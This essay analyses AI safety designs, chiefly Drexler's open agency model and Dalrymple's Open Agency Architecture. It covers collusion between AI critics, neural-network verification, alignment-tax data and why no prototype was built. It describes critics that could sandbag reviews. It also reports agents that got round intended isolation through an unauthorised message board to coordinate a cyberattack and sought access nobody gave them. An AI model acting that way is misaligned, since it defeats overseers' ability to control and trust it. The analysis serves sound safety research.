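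Sandbagging is a more serious problem for an open agency because the critics can do it too. A critic that deliberately overlooked a missing fire exit would produce a short, clear report that listed no faults, and people who read all of it would not learn that the exit was missing.

Model design may make reasoning even harder to follow. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Drexler had already accepted that planners might exchange unreadable messages while drafting. His open agency model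 could tolerate opaque planners if the critics were reliable, but critics built on looped Transformers would be just as opaque as the planners.

### Agents that were supposed to be separate

Drexler's argument about collusion applies only where developers have arranged the right circumstances, including diversity and independence.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a cyberattack that lasted several days. The agents did not meet Drexler's condition of diversity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that all of them were OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests, which gave them a similar background and a common interest in passing. None had the job of criticising the others.

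In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, describes about 1,200 completely separate agents that found an illicit way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. The agents therefore also failed the condition of independence. Cotra had previously assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others.

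The case involved similar agents with a common goal and a shared channel, the kind Drexler expected to collude. But it weakens the practical side of his argument, which relied on developers to control which systems communicate. One of the world's leading AI companies tried to do that and failed. An organisation that sets up an open agency therefore has to test whether its planners and critics are isolated, rather than rely on the design, preferably using agents that are trying to get round the isolation.

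The incident does not settle Drexler's dispute with Yudkowsky over whether much smarter systems could cooperate without exchanging messages, because these agents exchanged a great many. A better test would be to put AI critics from several companies in sealed environments, reward them for finding faults, and check whether they still protected a bad plan.

### People as reviewers

Co-Scientist and the co-mathematician meet the condition of human choice better than the other conditions, at least in principle. Whether they meet it in practice depends on whether people read what they approve.

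The co-mathematician can write a 20-page attempt at a proof in minutes, but according to Zheng and colleagues an expert may need days to verify it. If the system produced eight such attempts in a day and each took two days to check, the expert would need 16 days to check them all. When their paper appeared, two proofs the system had produced for another early user, Gergely Bérczi, were still in detailed human review.

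Mathematicians tend to associate a well-typeset document with careful reasoning, but language models produce flawless typesetting whether or not the argument works, which makes their output harder to check. The co-mathematician therefore labels its output a working document and uses margin notes to mark claims on which its AI reviewers have stalled. These notes help people decide where to look, but they don't cover flaws that every AI reviewer has missed.

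Lackenby could use a broken proof because he knew the subject, and he thought the system worked best for people who did. He asked what the point would be of having it solve a problem he knew nothing about. A company's board often can't limit itself to subjects it knows, as a mathematician can.

METR's investigators were experienced specialists, but they had a similar difficulty. Analyzing so many records manually would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol as a critic, even though it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

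This evidence shows that people review AI's work under poor conditions. It doesn't show how carefully they read plans, because the evaluations in the two Google papers measure the quality of the AI systems' output. Researchers could study this directly by planting known faults in plans, varying the plans' length and the number waiting for approval, and counting how many faults reviewers find. Any company that sells coding agents with plan approval could run such a study cheaply.

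### Drexler's later view

Drexler thinks events have supported his view. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* reviews two years of his newsletter, AI Prospects, and mentions Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025. In it, he argues that AI systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating those components has become a central problem. He also thinks so-called agentic products mostly organise work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals of their own.

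The essay restates the 2023 model and the argument about collusion with few changes. Drexler accepts that AI systems may cheat on their tasks or deceive people, but he regards these as engineering and governance problems that don't follow from capability itself.

Drexler was right about the general direction. In 2019 it was unusual to suggest that advanced AI would be a collection of parts with separate jobs, but by 2026 that fairly described Google's research tools. Having many components does not make a system safe, though. AutoGPT had several and was not considered a safe design. Drexler's argument depends on components being trained differently and on independent criticism, and developers have mostly left out both.

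Drexler's claim about tasks also looks weaker since METR's report. He writes that "bounded tasks don't engender convergent instrumental goals", meaning goals that help with almost anything, such as gaining resources or access. A cybersecurity test is about as bounded as a task can be, but OpenAI's agents still sought access that nobody had given them. Drexler could reply that a bounded task includes limits on authority and resources, and that OpenAI failed to enforce them. If so, the safety comes from enforcing those limits, and a small task isn't enough by itself.

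Customers may also want agents that work alone. The co-mathematician runs for many hours without human input because mathematicians often can't tell in advance which steps a problem will need. Zheng and colleagues say that current models judge unexpected difficulties far less well than people expect, but they let the system continue because stopping to ask each time would make it much less useful. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has underexplored.

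Drexler used a very small open agency to write his essay. Claude identified and summarised the main ideas of the series, and Drexler steered the revisions and edited the result. He could do this well because he had written all 27 articles and would notice if Claude got one wrong. Few boards will know a superhuman engineer's plan that thoroughly, so they will have to depend on critics, and the systems built since 2023 most need better ones.

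## Why no prototype came first: the explanations compared

Google built its research tools for scientists and mathematicians who wanted to use them. Dalrymple's design had no such users in 2023, and nobody built even a small working version before ARIA funded it. Five explanations are worth testing, and they lead to different predictions.

| Possible reason | What should then have happened |
|---|---|
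| Theory and tools were missing | Projects that needed no new theory went ahead |
| AI was too weak to write world models | People built toy versions by hand, and larger ones followed as AI improved |
| There were few people and little money | Prototypes appeared soon after ARIA started paying |
| No AI company would pay the alignment tax | Universities and charities built prototypes, but companies didn't |
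| Researchers put foundations before small tests | Theory advanced while tests waited, with or without money |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The small projects in the 2023 roadmaps help distinguish between them, because interns could have tried those projects without a model of the whole world.

### Missing theory and tools

Missing theory is enough to explain why the full design had no prototype. Kolly and Segerie wanted one formalism to cover seven kinds of model, from stochastic partial differential equations to probabilistic logic programs, with credal sets throughout. No such formalism existed, and without it nobody could write the world model needed to check a policy.

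A toy version is another matter. If the world has a finite list of states, planning for the worst case is an old technique. Let C(s, a) be the credal set for what happens after action a in state s, and let Vₜ(s) be the best chance of staying safe from week t to the end of the year that a planner can guarantee. For every safe state:

Vₜ(s) = max over a of min over P in C(s, a) of Σ P(s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

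Unsafe states always score 0, and safe states score 1 in the final week. The program works backwards from that week, finding the worst distribution for every action in each state and then picking the action whose worst case is best. With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten possible next states per action and 52 weeks, the calculation has 5.2 million terms, which a laptop can handle easily. Operations researchers had worked out this method by 2005 and called it robust dynamic programming.

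The method assumes that the worst distribution can change from week to week, which suits the worst-case guarantees Dalrymple mostly wanted. The lack of infra-Bayesian software was therefore a poor reason not to build a first demonstration. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation made a similar point about the new programming language, arguing that Python should be enough because it can compute anything another language can, even if people would prefer something easier to read.

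The solver project counts against this explanation too, since it relied on existing programs and still nobody did it.

### A million neurons

Kolly and Segerie wrote that neural-network verification went from handling a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. The 2017 figure is roughly right. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

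A million is also defensible. A 2022 test from the competition uses the image classifier VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and about 3.2 million neurons (64 × 224 × 224) in its first layer alone.

The number of neurons is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The usual kind of neuron, a ReLU, passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The difficulty for a complete verifier comes from the neurons that could be either on or off for the inputs being checked, because k of them allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. Slightly changing one pixel of a photograph leaves most neurons in VGG16, a large network, as they were. If only 20 can switch, there are at most about a million patterns. If all 300 neurons of a small network can switch, there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A policy for managing a river has to work in droughts and storms, so it may be more like the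 small network.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that verification "remains an open problem", and the 2026 report repeats the phrase. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track, which is less impressive than it sounds because a deliberately simple tool solved 46 per cent.

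The competition's networks vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Predictor of power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
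| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |

The two vision transformers use the architecture behind language models, but they are tiny. Their designers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification possible, and the models classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger. Dalrymple's design doesn't require anyone to verify a model of that size. People can read what the modellers write, and the checker has to check only the policy. A policy for controlling a few pumps might have a few thousand parameters.

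Computing limits make larger policies hard to verify. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponentially long, and in practice memory often runs out first. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried to split the work between two graphics processors. Their first method cut peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but it replaced some careful calculations with crude ones.

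Their example shows how the limits become too wide. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A program that stores only the separate limits on y₁ and y₂, each from −2 to 2, has to allow for anything from −4 to 4. Such errors multiply from layer to layer. In a network with six layers, the limits were wrong by about 750, so they were still sound but useless. A second method kept the limits exact and used 34 to 39 per cent less peak memory on wide networks.

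The tools also fall short of what Dalrymple meant by a proof. They don't have to supply a certificate when they declare a network safe, and the organisers call requiring one a longer-term goal. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most tools also use a model of the network with exact arithmetic, while real computers round. Verifiers that check the program as it actually runs can handle networks of at most 64 to 512 neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

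None of this ruled out a small prototype. The safety certificates in the table, by researchers at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon universities, are very close to one. For each of nine control tasks, a single network combines a model of how the system moves, the safety limits and a control policy. A verifier must then prove that the system respects the limits and stays within the accepted set from every state the certificate accepts. The design therefore includes a world model, a specification and a check. It would need a program that proposes policies to reach level 3, and credal sets in place of exact dynamics to resemble the OAA. The researchers built it for control engineering, without any theory of open agencies.

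### AI that could write the models

The second explanation starts from Kolly and Segerie's own statement that "This plan is impossible right now." They thought the modellers would need more ability than it takes to publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and they regarded the ability to publish there as the threshold for AI that improves itself. On this view, the plan could start only when AI was already dangerous, and everyone would have to agree not to use that AI for anything worse in the meantime. They therefore thought OpenAI's plan to have AI help with alignment research might be more realistic.

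That convincingly explains why nobody had a model of the world in 2023. But an engineer could write a model of two machines and a noise limit in an afternoon, so it's a bad reason for not having one.

Dalrymple may not have thought AI was too weak either. The sceptic who reviewed Kolly and Segerie's explanation for LessWrong recalled arguing with Dalrymple about whether AI systems from before mid-2024 could run a fully autonomous Tesla factory for a year at more than a tenth of normal productivity. The reviewer was very doubtful, and remembered Dalrymple as far more optimistic about getting useful work out of systems like GPT-4. If Dalrymple was that optimistic, he should also have expected GPT-4 to help with a toy world model.

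Since then AI has improved enough to test the explanation properly. Language models can write PRISM and can prove many programs correct from finished specifications. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, a verifier that two people at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and, unlike the winner, gave no wrong answers. One of the two, Stanley Bak, had worked on verification for years and helps to organise the competition, but large university teams had spent years on some of the tools Vibecheck beat.

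Better AI has made it much less work to build a checker, and somewhat less work to write formal models. If weak AI had been the main obstacle, we would expect people working on the OAA to have started joining the parts into one system in 2025 or 2026. ARIA's toolkit may become such a system, but the public record doesn't yet show a world model, a specification, a planner and a check running together.

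### Five people, perhaps

The best estimate of how many people worked on the OAA before the ARIA programme is "5?" full-time staff, from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a research index published in November 2023. One of its compilers, who signs as Gavin, warns that the index probably contains more than ten mistakes. It presents some of its other figures as even less certain.

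| Research agenda | Full-time staff | Resources | Results in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture | 5? | Very roughly £50m | Several teams working out details |
| Provably safe systems | 1?? | Unknown | Announcement of a plan |
| Boundaries | 1 | Under $100,000 | Problem statements |
| Extending learned concepts to new situations | 4? | Not given | A primer and a solved toy problem |
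| Interactions among language models | 4 | About $300,000 | Software and findings |

The £50m figure is misleading because it is probably a guess at the budget of Dalrymple's ARIA programme, which didn't open for another five months. The index lists three sources of money: the estate of Peter Eckersley, the computer scientist who founded the AI Objectives Institute and died in 2022; the "future funder" of Atlas Computing, a non-profit; and "the might of the post-Cummings British state", a joke about ARIA, for which the former government adviser Dominic Cummings had campaigned. The index doesn't give the amount from Eckersley's estate, so there is no reliable total for the period before ARIA.

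There was also no other team to join. Gavin hoped the OAA would merge with "provably safe systems", a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, but according to the index's figures, a merger would have added about one person. In a comment on *Davidad’s Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post about the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple said that he and Tegmark had discussed the similarities before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

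Even 50 people couldn't have built the OAA. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post feared that even a first rough round of training could take orders of magnitude more computing power than the best language models of 2024 to 2026. The work might also never end, because any new scientific finding could make the world model out of date. Another commenter was already experimenting with a small learned world model, but progress was slow for lack of computing power.

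Small projects in other agendas weaken the explanation that the OAA lacked staff. Four people studying how language models interact produced software on about $300,000, and a group of about the same size solved a toy problem in another field. A shortage of staff can explain why the OAA's supporters didn't finish everything on the roadmap, but not which things they left out or why the gap would persist after 2024, when ARIA was paying dozens of researchers.

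### Who would pay for the proof

AI companies had reasons not to take part. Kolly and Segerie thought the major ones would have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing.

Research on certified image classifiers gives a small, measured example of an alignment tax. Developers can train a network so that a verifier can prove its answers stay the same when someone changes every pixel slightly. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

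| Size of change to each pixel | Network | Correct on normal images | Provably correct | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks get more than 95 per cent of these images right. A company that wanted protection against the larger change would lose almost 40 percentage points of accuracy and could verify only about a third of the answers. For the smaller change, widening the network made it slightly more accurate but harder to verify, which is awkward for companies that improve AI mainly by making it bigger.

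None of the tools in the 2025 or 2026 rankings came from a company that develops frontier AI. Those companies were funding other safety research. In Gavin's view, the big laboratories seemed by late 2023 to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI that is better than they are at a task. By the index's estimate, OpenAI's scalable oversight team had 30 people and about $100m worth of computing.

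Companies do pay for verification when regulators require it. The aerospace company Collins contributed neural networks that predict when an aircraft part will wear out, because aviation authorities won't approve such software without strong evidence that it works. This supports Dalrymple's later choice of regulated industries for ARIA's demonstrations.

In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, he also suggested ways to make the tax easier to accept. He argued that the parts of the OAA suited the strengths of different companies, so the companies could share the work as countries share the International Space Station. Regulation could require the design for fairness as well as safety. Early versions might help the companies decide together how to spend their research budgets. These are reasonable ways to persuade a company that already believes in the plan.

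But a toy prototype carries no alignment tax, because nobody has to stop training a large model to verify a simulated pump. The companies' reluctance explains why the roadmap's third stage never happened as planned. It has little to do with the first stage, which was supposed to take place mainly in universities.

### Foundations before tests

This leaves the order in which people chose to work. The LessWrong reviewer wanted small prototypes before more mathematics.

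The reviewer had spoken to Dalrymple in person and found that he often had more specific tricks than Kolly and Segerie's post describes, but these didn't change the reviewer's mind much. The reviewer thought the plan needed examples. These would show how people could prove the safety of a robot factory designed by a superhuman AI, and whether an AI could control a housework robot or write software for people to run on their own computers. If such uses were out of scope, the reviewer wanted to know why that would be acceptable. The reviewer also believed the plan gave no safe way to automate safety research, so people might have to live with its limits permanently.

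Dalrymple had given a more modest example. In an Alignment Forum comment, listed on the page *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the plan's most likely failure was paralysis, in which the AI does nothing. But he thought people could probably specify some valuable tasks without causing paralysis. For instance, robots could install solar panels if they harmed no animals, did nothing irreversible to existing structures and spoke to people only from a strict script.

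This answers half of the reviewer's question well. An installer works on one roof at a time, and most of what can go wrong involves a few objects. The robot factory has suppliers, software and perhaps machines that no human understands. However, Dalrymple claimed only that people could specify the task. Someone would still have to model the roof, train the robot and find a proof. A simulation with one roof, one bird and a loose cable would have made an excellent prototype and shown the reviewer what was in scope.

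There are serious arguments for starting with mathematical foundations. If every team builds its toy system in a different formalism, nobody can join them together, and joining models is the central difficulty in building a world model. A working toy system may also not convince anyone, since the main doubts concern scale. Mathematics is also slow, so a project with a deadline has to begin it early. The relational model, Ammann's precedent for ARIA's theory work, dates from 1970, and IBM started on its main prototype about four years later.

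The precedent supports the reviewer as well. Edgar Codd's 1970 paper explains its theory with small tables of suppliers, parts and projects that a reader can check by hand. An author can start with foundations and still work through a small example, which often improves the foundations. Anyone building "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", for example, would have had to decide what the phrase meant.

Of the five explanations, this one fits the small projects best. The common language went ahead and got a large team of mathematicians, but the solver experiment and the video game, which would have produced evidence instead of theory, didn't go ahead before or after the funding. There is no sign that Dalrymple opposed prototypes. According to Soares, he had a toy example on his list of things to demonstrate. ARIA later invited researchers to build one, but building it never became anybody's main job.

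### Two other proposals

The paper that introduced AI safety via debate, by contrast, already contained an experiment. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI, published it in May 2018. The judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when the debaters chose them.

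The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether people can judge a debate between superhuman machines, but other researchers could repeat, attack and extend it. By 2022 critics could complain that debate didn't work yet, and in 2023 researchers at New York University reported that it did help people to supervise unreliable experts. Gavin's index lists both. Supporters of the OAA had no results to argue about in those years.

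Debate was easier to test because a tiny version needs only a judge, two debaters and a question with a known answer. As language models improved, researchers could use them as judges and debaters. The OAA has more parts, and its central claim, that a proof about a model will hold in the world, is harder to test. But Irving and his colleagues had also proposed something far beyond the AI of their day, and they still tested the smallest piece they could find.

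Bengio's "AI scientist" is the closer parallel. In May 2023 he proposed an AI that would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. Like the OAA, the proposal was an essay about a system nobody could build yet. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with about $30m from donors, to develop the idea. One of its first tasks was to show that the method worked.

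Neither man needed a prototype to raise money. Donors backed Bengio, one of the most famous people in the field, and ARIA backed Dalrymple on the basis of an application and a thesis. Bengio had one technical advantage. His university group had been training GFlowNets since 2021, so he could present his proposal as an extension of that work. GFlowNets are networks that learn to produce many candidate explanations, with better ones appearing more often. When a commenter suggested them for the OAA in 2023, Dalrymple liked the idea of trying them, but he had no group of his own that could do it.

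### After the money

ARIA's money solved the staffing problem. Perhaps five people had been working on the theory before, and ARIA paid for 22 theory projects. It also brought in economists, lawyers and supply-chain experts whom the forum posts would not have reached. But the money may also have removed a reason to build prototypes. In the 2023 roadmap, the early projects were meant to persuade companies to join. Once a public agency had promised £59m, the next stage could be funded without a demonstration such as a video game.

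Public funding had less effect on the order of work. ARIA's first call was for mathematical theory, and ARIA later cancelled the work that would have compared certified and uncertified controllers. Outsiders noticed the lack of visible results. One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post thought Dalrymple's team might be the best-funded AI safety group apart from Anthropic, and complained of never hearing about it. The money also could not reduce the alignment tax, and AI companies could ignore the gatekeeper as freely in 2026 as in 2023.

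ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call comes closest to what the sceptics wanted, since each team has to combine the parts and then have someone attack the result. The idea was already in the 2023 annex, which suggests, among "some other projects", using parts of the OAA to produce more formally verified software like the existing seL4 microkernel, and calls this "a natural intermediary step".

Taking that step in 2023 would have been slow. Verifying seL4 had taken the equivalent of decades of work by one expert, and the language models available then wouldn't have saved much of that work. The second explanation is strongest here, because AI that could write proofs made the project practical. But verifying a 50-line program that controls one simulated pump would have been a far smaller job.
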